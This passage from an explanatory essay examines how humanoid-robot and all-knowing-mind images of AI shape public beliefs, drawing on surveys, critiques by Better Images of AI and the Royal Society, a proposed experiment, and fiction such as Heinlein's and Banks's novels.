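Many people's fears don't seem to depend on physical force. Cave and colleagues asked respondents about eight common ideas of what AI might do, four hopeful and four frightening. One, which didn't mention robots or weapons, was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Of the respondents, 44% had heard of this idea, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely to come true. More respondents, 51%, were concerned that people might rely too much on machines, which could replace humans in jobs and relationships.

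### Whether images of robots change what people believe

Critics think the humanoid picture is harmful. Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit project that creates and collects alternative pictures, argues that images of sentient robots hide the responsibility of the people who develop AI, suggest that robots are involved when they aren't, and may spread fear. The Royal Society report warns that attention to humanoids could distract people from existing problems, such as biased decisions by software. It adds that a debate about the future of work will go wrong if it considers only robots that directly replace people.

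These concerns are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. The Royal Society report relies on the judgement of its workshop participants, and the Better Images of AI guide draws on a year of discussions with over 100 experts. Experts can explain why an image is inaccurate, but their opinions don't show how much it changes what readers believe. Cave and colleagues looked for references to fiction in their survey responses. Only 14 people mentioned any, and two of them named *The Terminator*, which is too few for a conclusion either way.

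*Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Brink and colleagues of more than 240 children aged 3 to 18. Those over nine found a very human-like robot much creepier than a machine-like one, while younger children found neither very creepy. So a machine's appearance can affect how older children feel about it, but the study doesn't show that a picture of a creepy robot would change anyone's beliefs about a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays.

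A Royal Society survey found that British people worried more about AI in household robots and self-driving cars than in policing or medical diagnosis, as Ashley Rodriguez (2017) reports in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*. Images from films might have contributed to this, but so might ordinary caution, since a car can run someone over. In the UK government survey, "scary" became a more common answer while "robot" became less common, which gives some reason to doubt that fear of AI depends mainly on robots.

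To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give randomly chosen readers the same article about software such as a program that decides who receives a welfare payment. Some would see a humanoid robot above the article, others a photograph of a government office, and the rest no picture. The researchers would then ask who was responsible for a wrong decision, what else the software could do and how worried the readers were. If the groups gave different answers, the picture would be the likely cause. But a small difference after one article wouldn't rule out a larger effect from years of films and headlines.

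### The single mind that is best at everything

Some writers replace the robot with a single disembodied mind that is better than people at everything. This picture also has a long history in fiction. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people worship the one vast system they depend on, and then it breaks down. The computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has no body beyond its mainframe and can take on several personalities, male and female.

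In some ways, current AI is closer to the disembodied mind than to the robot. Most AI has no body, millions of people can talk to one model at once, and the developer of a closed model can change or stop every copy. Heinlein's computer also resembles a language model that plays different characters for different users.

But this picture also leaves out a lot. Several developers make models of similar strength, and the leader has often changed. Two copies of one model can work for rival companies and pursue conflicting aims. Even the best models have weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. The mind also needs chips, electricity and people to maintain both, so it isn't really disembodied. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels at least allow for more than one powerful system, since many AIs called Minds help to govern a society.

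The pictures of AI as a humanoid robot and as an all-knowing mind both simplify it into a single character with a will of its own. Better Images of AI objects that robot pictures hide human responsibility, and the same objection applies to the all-knowing mind. If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, either picture hides the fact that the bank chose to use the software and somebody chose its training data.

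The pictures could also mislead people about their own jobs in different ways. A bookkeeper who expects AI to arrive as a robot at the next desk may not notice how much of the work software can already do. An electrician who expects one mind to be best at everything may expect a machine to be able to rewire an old house sooner than is likely.
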